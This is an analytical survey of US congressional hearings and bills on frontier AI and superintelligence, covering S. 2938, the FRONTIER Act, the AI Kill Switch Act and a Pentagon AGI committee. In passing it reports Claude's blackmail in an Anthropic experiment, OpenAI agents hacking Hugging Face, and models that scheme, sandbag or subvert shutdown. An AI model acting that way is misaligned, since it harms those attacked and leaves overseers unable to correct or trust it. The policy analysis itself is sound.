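Nobody at the hearing said what should happen if a system crossed the line. In 2026, two representatives who had not taken part in the hearing, George Whitesides (D-California) and Pat Harrigan (R-North Carolina), introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would track how capable frontier systems are becoming at doing AI research on their own.

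### The AGI Safety Act

Krishnamoorthi made the morning's most direct promise of legislation. In his opening statement he showed a clip, which he said came from *The Matrix*, of people fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control." He defined AGI as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities and can take action without human intervention." The usual definition does not include the second condition. Like Jacob Helberg of the US-China commission, he then claimed, without offering evidence, that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI.

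He then said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it is safe." He was working on a bill, the AGI Safety Act, that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to humans. He called this common sense.

Both requirements would be hard to write into a statute. Mowshowitz agreed with the aim but noted that nobody knows how to ensure that AGI has human values. A regulator would also need a way to test for those values, and someone would have to decide whose values count. People usually obey the law partly because courts can fine or imprison them, but a court can't imprison a model. Congress would have to make the developer or the user responsible for what the system does, and Krishnamoorthi didn't say which.

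Like the Romney group's bill, a rule about release would also not cover a company's internal use of a system. And Congress can't stop a Chinese company from releasing a model in China. Still, Krishnamoorthi proposed a duty for American developers at a hearing the majority had called to discuss a race with China.

The bill does not appear to have been introduced by early October 2026. MeriTalk reported it as upcoming on the day of the hearing, and *You get to help the AGI Safety Act in Congress*, a LessWrong post, noted soon afterwards that Krishnamoorthi hadn't introduced it yet. On the day of the hearing, he and Moolenaar introduced a different bill, which would keep federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models.

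### An agreement with China

Moulton argued that domestic rules would not be enough, because he worried most about what China would do. He wanted something like the Geneva Conventions that had "a chance at least at limiting" adversaries' most extreme uses of AI. When he asked Mahnken which rules should be non-negotiable, Mahnken said the world was very far from such an agreement because nobody knew how AI would unfold. Mahnken recommended that the United States lead its allies toward a democratic approach.

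Mahnken had cited the same uncertainty to explain why AI's development was hard to predict, but he did not see it as a reason to slow down. One could as easily argue that governments should negotiate early because they don't know when the dangerous systems will arrive. His caution about treaties probably came more from his view of China than of AI.

Beall said the United States needed to know what it wanted on three subjects: AI's effect on the nuclear and missile balance, weapons that kill without human direction, and superintelligence. Moulton's time ran out just after Beall compared people next to a superintelligence to snails next to people.

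Moulton asked Clark to reply in writing. The main rule in Clark's answer was that a person should stay involved in high-risk decisions. To promote such rules abroad, he recommended tighter export controls, faster adoption of AI by national security agencies, and permanent authorization of CAISI, all of which the United States can do alone. He said export controls would preserve the country's bargaining position, but he did not mention an agreement on superintelligence.

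### Jobs

Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, asked Clark which workers AI would hurt most. He said people mainly used Anthropic's models for programming and office paperwork, and that for now the technology helped workers do more. Khanna later asked what Congress should do about the jobs of young graduates. Clark wanted AI companies to publish more data on how customers use their models. Khanna said data was fine and asked for other ideas, and Clark repeated that they had to start with data.

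Mowshowitz found this evasive, because Amodei had publicly predicted that AI could automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Beall went much further than Clark, saying that many AI companies openly wanted to replace people in all jobs. He worried about a future in which people were "not just unemployed, but they are unemployable," and thought the industry's promises of a universal basic income would lead to the gulag. His only argument for that was that he had studied history, but he was the only witness who started from the companies' stated goal of AGI when answering a question about work.

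### What the members talked about

| Member | Most of their time went to | Said "AGI" or "superintelligence" | Raised AI beyond human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi (D) | Chinese surveillance, DeepSeek and chips | Yes | Yes |
| Moolenaar (R) | Keeping chips from China | No | No |
| Carson (D) | Propaganda and deepfakes | No | No |
| LaHood (R) | The moratorium on state AI laws | No | No |
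| Dunn (R) | AI that blackmails or deceives people | Yes | Yes |
| Moulton (D) | State laws and an international agreement | No | No |
| Johnson (R) | Data centers abroad, and speed against safety | No | No |
| Torres (D) | Energy and chips for the race | Yes | No |
| Hinson (R) | Chinese theft of American AI | No | No |
| Brown (D) | Workers | No | No |
| Nunn (R) | China's military and commercial AI | No | No |
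| Tokuda (D) | Budget cuts and paying for infrastructure | Yes | Yes |
| Moran (R) | Winning the race, and electricity | No | Yes |
| Khanna (D) | Outside verification and jobs | No | No |

Of the 14 members, three Democrats and one Republican used "AGI" or "superintelligence" themselves. Two members from each party raised the possibility of AI acting beyond human control, but they were not the same four. Torres spoke of superintelligence only as a prize. Moran described systems that rewrite themselves but did not say "AGI." Dunn used the term once, in passing, when he asked Mahnken what mistakes Congress might make "in the AGI world."

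Dunn was probably the only member who spent most of his time on the risk of AI acting against people. Six members mainly discussed how to beat China or keep technology from it: Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar, Torres, Moran, and Ashley Hinson and Zach Nunn of Iowa. Some of these classifications are debatable; Moran, for example, discussed both subjects. Only André Carson of Indiana and Khanna spoke without mentioning China or the AI race.

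Some of the language about the race with China also resembled the AI industry's. Nunn warned that the Chinese company Zhipu intended to "lock in Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets before the West." OpenAI's global affairs team published a piece that week describing Zhipu in nearly the same words.

### Was Washington waking up?

*Washington is waking up to AGI*, Transformer's newsletter that Friday, claimed that members had shown an awareness that "would have been unthinkable just months ago." Peter Wildeford, an AI policy writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the hearing the "most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history."

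In July 2023, Richard Blumenthal spent much of a round of questions asking three experts about superhuman AI, and they had time to answer. In June 2025, Tokuda ran out of time before anyone could respond. The change was in who raised the subject. In 2023 it was mostly Blumenthal, at hearings about regulating AI. In June 2025, both Republicans and Democrats raised it at a hearing about China, although the chairman had not brought it up.

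Transformer also chose evidence that favored its optimism. It quoted or mentioned seven members, half of those who spoke, and left out Torres, who had discussed superintelligence as something to win. It quoted Johnson on how frightened members were, but not his conclusion about winning. The newsletter did acknowledge that its optimism might be wishful thinking, recalled a similar burst of attention in the spring of 2023, and noted that Congress seemed about to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate voted that measure down the following week.

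Mowshowitz thought most of the talk was rhetoric that assumed the important thing was whether democracies "win," often without explaining what winning meant. The table broadly supports him. A summary of the hearing in Nimitz Tech's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) also began its highlights with electricity and computing power. But he also saw "some very good signs" and considered the hearing a start. He and Transformer disagreed mainly about how much to expect from a committee whose whole purpose is competition with China, and less about what had happened.

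Two of the members later proposed legislation. In late June 2026 Moran introduced a bill to make AI developers report safety incidents, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). A month later he and Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Beall's organization, the AI Policy Network, supported the bill.

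In 2025 Khanna asked whether some outside checks should be mandatory. In September 2026 he announced a much tougher plan: at least a temporary ban on AI that improves itself without human input, and independent auditors inside every frontier company, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*.

The hearing probably led to little of this. In the meantime, OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, and leaders of the AI industry were asking for a slowdown. Moran's incident-reporting bill came before the hack became public, so he was not only reacting to it. WLRN reported that the House had only the week of September 14 to act before breaking until after the midterm elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson had said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed.

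## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025

On September 29, 2025, twelve days after Nancy Mace's hearing, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI models to take part in a testing program at the Energy Department, much like the classified program Mark Beall had proposed in June. The two senators had left AGI and superintelligence out of their 2023 framework, but in this bill they defined superintelligence and asked the department for options to prevent or manage it. The bill does not appear to have had a vote, but in 2026 House members from both parties introduced their own bills covering parts of the same work.

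### Which models and which developers

The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Romney's group had used in S. 5616. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from public information, puts GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations and xAI's Grok 4 at roughly 5 × 10^26. By those estimates, the bill would cover Grok 4 but not GPT-4, which used about a fifth of the threshold, even though Hawley and Blumenthal had named GPT-4 in 2023 as an example of a model that should require a license. Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, and the bill doesn't require them to report it, so a company near the threshold would at first decide for itself whether the law applied.

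The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law. Changing the threshold would therefore be about as hard as passing a new bill.

The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a covered AI system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Taking steps to start a training run also counts. The bill has no exemption for small organizations, so a university group that substantially modified a very large open model would have the same duties as the company that built it.

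The bill would require developers to participate in the program and give the department the materials it requests, which may include the system's code, training data, weights and architecture. The government could therefore obtain the model itself, whereas under S. 5616 the developer would have run the government's evaluation and submitted the results.

### A ban on release, but no test to pass

Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting those two duties. Deploying means giving someone outside the company access to the system, whether by selling it, offering it online or publishing its weights.

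The bill sets no standard that a model must meet in testing before its release. A developer that had cooperated with the testing could legally release a model even if the testers concluded that it was likely to escape its operators' control. Under S. 5616, an official could have prohibited that release.

But the bill doesn't specify what participating involves or limit how long the tests may take, whereas S. 5616 allowed 90 days for each review. If the department didn't count a company as having participated until testing was complete, the company would have to wait however long the tests took.

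The ban and the program also appear to cover different periods. The ban has no start date, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, while the department would have 90 days to set up the program. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the bill does not end the ban then. Under a literal reading, a company couldn't release a covered model before the program opened or after it closed, because there would be no program to participate in. A court would probably avoid that reading.

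A violation would cost at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. How much that hurts depends on the developer.

| Developer | Revenue per day | Minimum fine as a share of daily revenue |
|---|---|---|
| A company with $500 million a year | $1.4 million | 73% |
| A company with $5 billion a year | $13.7 million | 7.3% |
| A company with $50 billion a year | $137 million | 0.7% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent, with about $350 billion in 2024 | About $960 million | 0.1% |

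The minimum fine would probably not hurt the largest companies, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a trade press analysis, called the fine high enough to do so. A full year of minimum fines comes to $365 million, which is less than Alphabet's revenue for half an ordinary day. The same fine would ruin the university group almost immediately. The government could ask for more than the minimum, but the senators gave no guidance on when it should.

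### What the Energy Department would do

The program would estimate how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident." The term covers a loss of control, scheming, a risk that an adversary will weaponize the model, a threat to critical infrastructure, or a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. It also covers an attempt at any of these.

Some of these risks are fairly easy to test for. The department's staff could build a copy of a power company's network and see whether a model can break in. It is less clear how they would test a model for the erosion of labor markets, since that depends on how thousands of employers use the model.

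Some of the tests would be classified. Teams would try to jailbreak each model (talk or trick it out of its safety training), using methods at least as good as those they expect real attackers to use. Where feasible, the department would also arrange independent assessments. It would give each developer a report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them.

Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, and update it at least once a year. The plan would have to include an analysis of the test results, including any signs that models can copy themselves or automate AI development. It would also include recommended standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically, and advice on whether the country needs a new office, a new agency or more money.

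Licensing was the main idea in the 2023 framework, but under the 2025 bill the department would only make recommendations about it. If the program opened on the 90th day, its staff would have about nine months to hire testers, examine the models and write the first plan.

### When is a system out of control?

Under the bill, a "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which a system fits any of seven descriptions. The system might behave contrary to its instructions or programming, deviate from its operators' rules, change its safety constraints without permission, operate beyond its intended scope, pursue goals its operators didn't intend, or subvert oversight or shutdown. The seventh description is a catch-all for a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity."

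If a bank tells its chatbot to answer customers only in English and it answers one in Spanish, it has gone against its operator's instruction. That fits the first description and probably the second. A lawyer could argue that the word "otherwise" shows that the senators had harmful behavior in mind throughout, but only the catch-all mentions harm.

Nobody would be fined for the Spanish answer, because the definition only determines what the department measures. But almost every chatbot occasionally ignores an instruction. If each lapse counted as loss of control, the department would have to tell Congress that loss of control is nearly certain for every model, even harmless ones. The testers would need a stricter working definition to produce a useful number.

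The bill defines scheming as behavior by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators, for example by hiding its "true capabilities and objectives" or trying to subvert oversight or shutdown. Claude's blackmail in Anthropic's experiment looks like a loss of control under the bill, since its operators had not intended it to protect itself. It is less clear whether the blackmail is also scheming, because a blackmailer has to make the threat openly.

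A model that deliberately fails a test of its hacking skills fits the definition of scheming much better, but testers would have to show that it failed on purpose and have some idea of its true objectives. Bengio told senators in 2023 that developers can't check what goal a system has learned, and the bill doesn't offer a way to do so.

### Superintelligence in three parts

To count as artificial superintelligence under the bill, AI must have all three of these characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

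1. It can operate autonomously and effectively "for long stretches of time" in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks."
3. It can potentially modify or enhance its own functions independently, in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control and that pose "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity."

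The second part is close to the usual definition of AGI, because a system only has to match people. The bill doesn't define a long stretch of time, so some existing models may already meet the first part, such as Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR estimates a time horizon of 12 hours.

The third part narrows the definition. A system that is better than any scientist at every kind of science but can't change its own weights or code would fail this part, though most people would call it superintelligent. It might still qualify if an engineer could easily give it access to its own code and the computers to retrain itself, since the definition includes AI that "can easily be modified."

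A system that designs a more powerful successor, the danger Beall had described to Nathaniel Moran, is another awkward case, because the third part is about a system's own functions and a successor is arguably a separate system. Elsewhere, the bill calls for test results on automated AI development, so the department would still have to study such a system however it was classified.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, sought to ban superintelligence, which they defined in words similar to those of S. 2938. According to WLRN, their definition covered systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities," or that are capable enough to dominate people, for example by overthrowing the US government. A system that only equaled people would therefore qualify. Under S. 2938, such a system would have to meet two other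 conditions, and the result would be a study rather than a ban.

### Options up to "potential nationalization"

Two of the program's duties mention superintelligence. Under the first, the department would provide test results and risk assessments to help Congress determine whether "controlled AI systems" could reach superintelligence, exceed human control or threaten humanity's existence.

The second is to draw up options for preventing or managing the development of superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise", including "potential nationalization or other strategic measures." Biometric Update called this perhaps the most controversial clause in the bill.

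The clause would let the Energy Department list nationalization as an option, but not take over a company. Congress would almost certainly have to pass another law for that. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills without such a law, and the Supreme Court made him give them back.

It is also unclear whether the department would have to prepare the options in advance or only once superintelligence looked likely, and the bill doesn't set a standard for "likely." Waiting would be risky if the last steps toward superintelligence went quickly. The yearly plan partly solves this, because it must include options for any "scenarios of imminent concern" that the tests reveal.

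The phrase "preventing or managing" covers nearly opposite policies. A government that nationalized an AI company could shut down its most dangerous project, or it could finish the project and keep the result, which would be close to what the US-China commission wanted. The senators probably had shutting projects down in mind, since the rest of the bill is about finding and containing risks, but their wording allows both.

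Hawley and Blumenthal's announcement included none of this. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, quotes Hawley on national security, civil liberties and labor protections, and Blumenthal on unsafe products, but neither quotation mentions superintelligence. The 2023 press releases were similarly cautious.

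### A dangerous model that never leaves the company

MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post that gives its author's own views, called the bill "an exciting step" and praised its focus on loss of control, weapons and scheming. The post described the mention of nationalization as a sign that the senators took superintelligence seriously. It also supported the precedent of imposing costs on AI development when necessary, "even small ones."

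Its most important reservation was about models that a company hasn't released. If a developer trains a system that is extremely good at designing new AI systems and lets only its own staff use it, the system isn't "deployed" as the bill uses the word, so the ban doesn't apply. It called for developers to disclose information before training a system and before using it internally, because superintelligence could threaten everyone before its release to customers.

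The bill gives the department slightly more power here than that criticism suggests. A covered developer must hand over materials on request, even if it has released nothing, or face the fine. But the department can't ask about a model it doesn't know exists, and the bill doesn't require companies to announce their models. A company could also argue that a model used only by its own staff isn't "for use in interstate or foreign commerce."

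The other request was for a plan to deal with superintelligence developed abroad, probably through international agreements that governments could verify. The senators could add this to the list of subjects for the yearly plan without changing the rest of the bill. Getting China to agree would be much harder, as Beall and Thomas Mahnken made clear in June.

### Objections

In *Review*, a short commentary on a chemical security blog, Coyle (2025) pointed out that the bill provides no new funding. The proposal from Romney's group would have authorized $50 million for its office. The Energy Department could start with its existing supercomputers and national laboratories, and Congress could provide money separately. Even so, opening a program within 90 days to test the most advanced AI models would be very difficult without a dedicated budget.

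Coyle also thought that requiring companies to provide information, under threat of a penalty, made the bill a regulatory scheme in practice, and one "certain to morph" into active regulation. He correctly noted that nothing in the bill prohibits the department from regulating, but an agency generally needs Congress to grant it that power. Still, the senators clearly intended the program to lead to permanent rules, since they asked for recommendations on licensing. The missing time limit is a stronger argument that the bill amounts to licensing, because the department can make a company wait indefinitely, which has nearly the same effect as a refusal.

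Coyle worried that the bill put no limit on how the department could share what it collected, including through requests under the Freedom of Information Act. That law already exempts trade secrets and classified information, so a rival probably couldn't get a company's weights through a request. Theft is a more serious danger, because the department could end up holding the weights of every frontier model in one place, and the bill sets no security standard for storing them.

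For the public, the problem is too much secrecy. Blumenthal promised that the program would provide "the public with the information necessary to benefit from AI promises," but the bill doesn't require the department to publish anything. Test reports go to the developers and the yearly plan goes to Congress. Jack Clark had warned that developers could game the tests if they were public, which is a good reason to keep the tests secret but a weaker one to withhold a summary of the results.

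As in S. 5616, the compute threshold is a rough guide to danger. Biometric Update noted that some high-risk systems might fall below it, and although the Secretary could propose a new definition, that would address the problem only slowly.

Daniel Ho, a Stanford professor quoted in the same article, had cautioned that testing before release is "important, but it is not enough," and wanted developers to report what goes wrong afterward. S. 2938 defines an adverse AI incident in detail but does not require anyone to report one. The House bills of 2026 would largely fill that gap.

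### More than a year in committee

The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, had spent much of a hearing that May arguing against prior approval. *S. 2938* (2025), a page on the bill tracker Legisletter, still listed the referral as the latest action in June 2026.

The attack on Hugging Face that summer gave the sponsors a new argument. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September that Hawley and Blumenthal had written to congressional leaders asking for a vote. They wrote that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about whether AI agents could wreak havoc on the country's cyber infrastructure, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." But Speaker Johnson was in no hurry, and President Trump had called the idea that AI could take over the world a hoax.

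Hawley promoted a different approach at a Senate hearing on September 30. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he said companies should be liable when they design AI agents recklessly and the agents cause serious harm. He said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence and wanted to hold companies accountable "rather than all of this talk about the end of the world."

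This is consistent with S. 2938, which would have the government find out whether the threat is real, but it moves him back toward lawsuits, which he preferred to a new agency in 2023. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey from November, mentions the liability bill he introduced with Democrat Chris Murphy but does not mention S. 2938 in its section on frontier model safety.

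### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft grew mainly out of the fight over state laws. For three years, states would lose the power to regulate how companies develop AI models, but they could still regulate how people use them. In return, large developers would have to plan for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

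*Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) describes the reaction to the draft as "near-universal rejection", but the groups it names are labor unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission. The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills, because up to eight committees could have claimed jurisdiction over a single bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved 11 of the resulting bills in July and that none had reached the floor by mid-September.

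The safety rules became a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23 with two more members from each party. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach two days earlier. Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, one of these cosponsors, called the breach "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Obernolte's office. The breach made the bill more urgent but didn't inspire it, since the draft was nearly seven weeks old by then.

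The bill uses the same threshold as S. 2938 but explicitly counts later training, such as fine-tuning. A Commerce Department official could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it. That suits companies that don't want the rules to cover more models, but it is a strange choice for safety, because better algorithms would let developers build dangerous models with less compute over time.

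The main difference from S. 2938 is who does the checking. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of duties:

- Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks by the time it is released, and report critical safety incidents.
- A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. An outside auditor checks once a year whether it does.
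- A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also retain a licensed private verifier, which judges whether its safety measures are good enough.

"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill sets no upper limit on that risk, so a verifier might approve a model with a small chance of killing thousands of people if it also seemed likely to cure a common cancer. The developer would choose the verifier. To limit conflicts of interest, the Commerce Department would have to confirm that verifiers are independent of the industry and revoke the licenses of any that stop being independent.

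The tiers also have a gap for companies without revenue. A company that raised $20 billion to build superintelligence and planned to sell nothing until it succeeded would stay in the lowest tier. S. 2938 has no revenue test and would treat that company like any other developer.

In most other ways the FRONTIER Act is stronger. It covers internal use, which MIRI was worried about. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Violating an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, so the chatbot that answers in Spanish would not qualify. Such an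 incident could result from a model "evading control" of its developer or user, among other causes, but the summary does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding their own requirements on the same subjects, which would affect laws in California, New York and Illinois. On November 19, Trahan outlined a version that would let stronger state laws remain in force. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her version would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new ones, and she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The text of her version wasn't public by the end of November.

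### The AI Kill Switch Act

On the same day the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their bill to require shutdown controls. Lieu's office justified the bill by citing the Hugging Face breach and the Commerce Department's need to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes two tests for coverage. Training the system must cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and a company offering it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If that description is exact, the bill might not cover a new model in its first year, when its developer knows least about how it behaves.

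The article also points out that the bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. The bill covers only incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems offered to outsiders. The breach began during an internal test of a model OpenAI hadn't released. S. 2938 has the same gap, but it is more surprising here because the sponsors already had an example of an incident the bill might exclude.

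The penalties, up to $2 million a day or $20 million for defying an emergency order, are larger than the minimum in S. 2938. The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue those orders. That conflicts with the FRONTIER Act, which would make the Commerce Department's orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would have to choose between the two bills or rewrite one of them.

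In late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, their fourth-ranking post, and he wanted the bill passed before the new Congress began.

### Measuring how much AI builds AI

Reps. George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in August 2026. Whitesides's office described it as a response to the breach and to "Pacing the Frontier," a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

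CAISI would have to track how well AI systems do AI research and measure this directly in its tests before a model's release. It could also ask companies for internal figures, such as how much work their AI systems complete without human review. This bill is the closest of the three House bills to the third part of Hawley and Blumenthal's definition, and it would cover systems that build successors, which their definition might miss.

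It is also the weakest, because it would work through CAISI's testing agreements. Companies sign these voluntarily, so a company that wanted to keep its figures private could decline. The bill does not appear to have left committee by early December.

| | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Cooperate with government tests | Publish safety plans, report incidents, pay for outside checks | Keep the ability to slow or shut down a system | Give federal evaluators figures on AI-driven research |
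| Who checks | Energy Department | Private auditors and verifiers | Homeland Security Department | CAISI |
| Model used only inside the company | Materials on request | Covered | Apparently not covered | Covered if the company has an agreement |
| Strongest government power | Fine for not cooperating | Suspend development, release or internal use | Order a shutdown | Request data |

### In the Senate and the next Congress

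According to WLRN, Majority Leader John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Cruz were also revising a broader bill that Thune and Klobuchar had first introduced in 2023. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes what seems to be the same draft. It would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws. Accepting the power to block models would be a major change for Cruz, who in May 2025 called support for prior approval foolish, but he would also get the preemption he wanted then.

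Sanders and Casar went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Crowell & Moring, they introduced the bill in both chambers in September, and it would also pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up a federal agency to protect the public.

All of these bills will expire unless they pass before the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Blumenthal will be in the majority again and Cruz will lose his chairmanship. Any bill Democrats pass will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

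## The Pentagon committee on AGI in the defense act for fiscal 2026

While S. 2938 sat in committee, a much milder provision on AGI became law. On July 31, 2025, Mike Rounds introduced S. 2604, a bill to require the Pentagon to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee." Less than five months later, President Trump signed the defense act for fiscal 2026, which created the committee in Section 1535 as the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Its members are among the most senior people in the Pentagon, but it has no staff or budget of its own, and in mid-2026 the public still couldn't tell whether it had met.

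### What Rounds proposed

Rounds was one of the four senators whose 2024 roadmap had asked committees to define AGI. He introduced his own bill, *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025), without cosponsors. It defines AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks," as distinct from narrow systems designed for specific tasks. The word "potential" makes this definition fairly loose, because a company could claim that its current model would reach that level with more training.

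The steering committee would have followed the technologies leading toward AGI, assessed how adversaries were approaching it, analyzed its military uses, planned a defense against it, and written a strategy for the Pentagon to adopt AGI. The strategy had to cover ethical and policy guardrails and the resources required, including "purchase commitments, financing arrangements, or loans or loan guarantees."

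With a purchase commitment, the government promises to buy a product before anyone has made it. A company could use that promise to borrow money for a data center. With a loan guarantee, the government repays the lender if the company can't. Either would let the Pentagon encourage a company to build AGI while spending little at first, although taxpayers would carry much of the risk. The US-China commission had recommended multiyear contracts for a similar purpose. Rounds's bill would only have had the committee consider these options in its strategy, without authorizing any loans or purchases.

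### Into the defense act

It isn't clear whether S. 2604 or the defense bill's provision came first. Rounds introduced S. 2604 three weeks after the Senate Armed Services Committee, on which he sits, approved its defense bill by 26 votes to 1 on July 9 (*FY2026 NDAA Executive Summary*). He may have been proposing something new or separately publishing what the committee had already accepted. In either case, his definition reached the defense bill. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, quotes the same wording from an earlier version of the act.

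The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation traces the final text to Section 1626 of the Senate's defense bill and Section 235 of the House's. A summary of the House bill on the bill-tracking site BillTrack50 mentions an initiative to study AI's implications for national security, which may be Section 235.

The two chambers never formed a conference committee to settle their differences. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated a compromise and released it in December as an amendment to an unrelated bill. Goss reports in *The FY26 National Defense Authorization Act* that the House passed it by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20. Both votes were on the whole 1,259-page act.

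### The two texts compared

| | S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | "Potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" | None |
| General policy | None | A policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, and for reducing their risks |
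| Technology | The path of models and technologies that "would support achievement" of AGI | A forecast, over several time horizons, of those that "could enable" AGI |
| Adversaries | Their path toward "the goal of achieving" AGI | Their possible uses of AI, including "any pursuit or development" of AGI |
| Military effects | Applications and implications of AGI | Effects on commanders of putting advanced or general-purpose AI into Pentagon networks |
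| Strategy | Adoption of AGI, with purchase commitments, loans and public-private partnerships | "Risk-informed adoption, governance, and oversight" of advanced or general-purpose AI |
| Defense | Against adversaries' use of AGI | Against adversaries' use of advanced AI, including AGI |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least once every three months |

The list of members, the date of the report and the end date are the same in both.

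The committee's name no longer mentions AGI, but four of its six duties still do in the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The other two, the study of military effects and the adoption strategy, refer to "advanced or general purpose" AI. That phrase could describe chatbots the Pentagon already uses, so a strategy for today's products might satisfy this part of the law. The new duty to write a general policy partly makes up for this, because it covers the adoption of future systems, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI. Congress therefore still wants a plan for adopting AGI, but it no longer asks the committee to consider loans and advance purchases.

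The act does not define AGI, so the committee has to choose its own definition. When the compromise came out, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition, under which AGI can match or exceed people "across any task." Rounds's definition had required only most cognitive tasks, so a committee using it would probably expect AGI sooner. Leaving the term undefined does less harm here than it would in a licensing law, because no company's duties depend on the definition. The general policy also has to cover any system more advanced than those that exist, whatever people call it.

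Rounds's bill already included guardrails, but Section 1535 specifies that they are meant to prevent misuse and keep "appropriate human decision making," to the extent practical. The committee must also assess how AI would affect commanders, including whether people could override it. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to put an off-switch in every system, and it doesn't mention loss of control. An override that works on a targeting program might fail on a system that tries to avoid being shut down, but the committee could fulfill its duty without examining that case.

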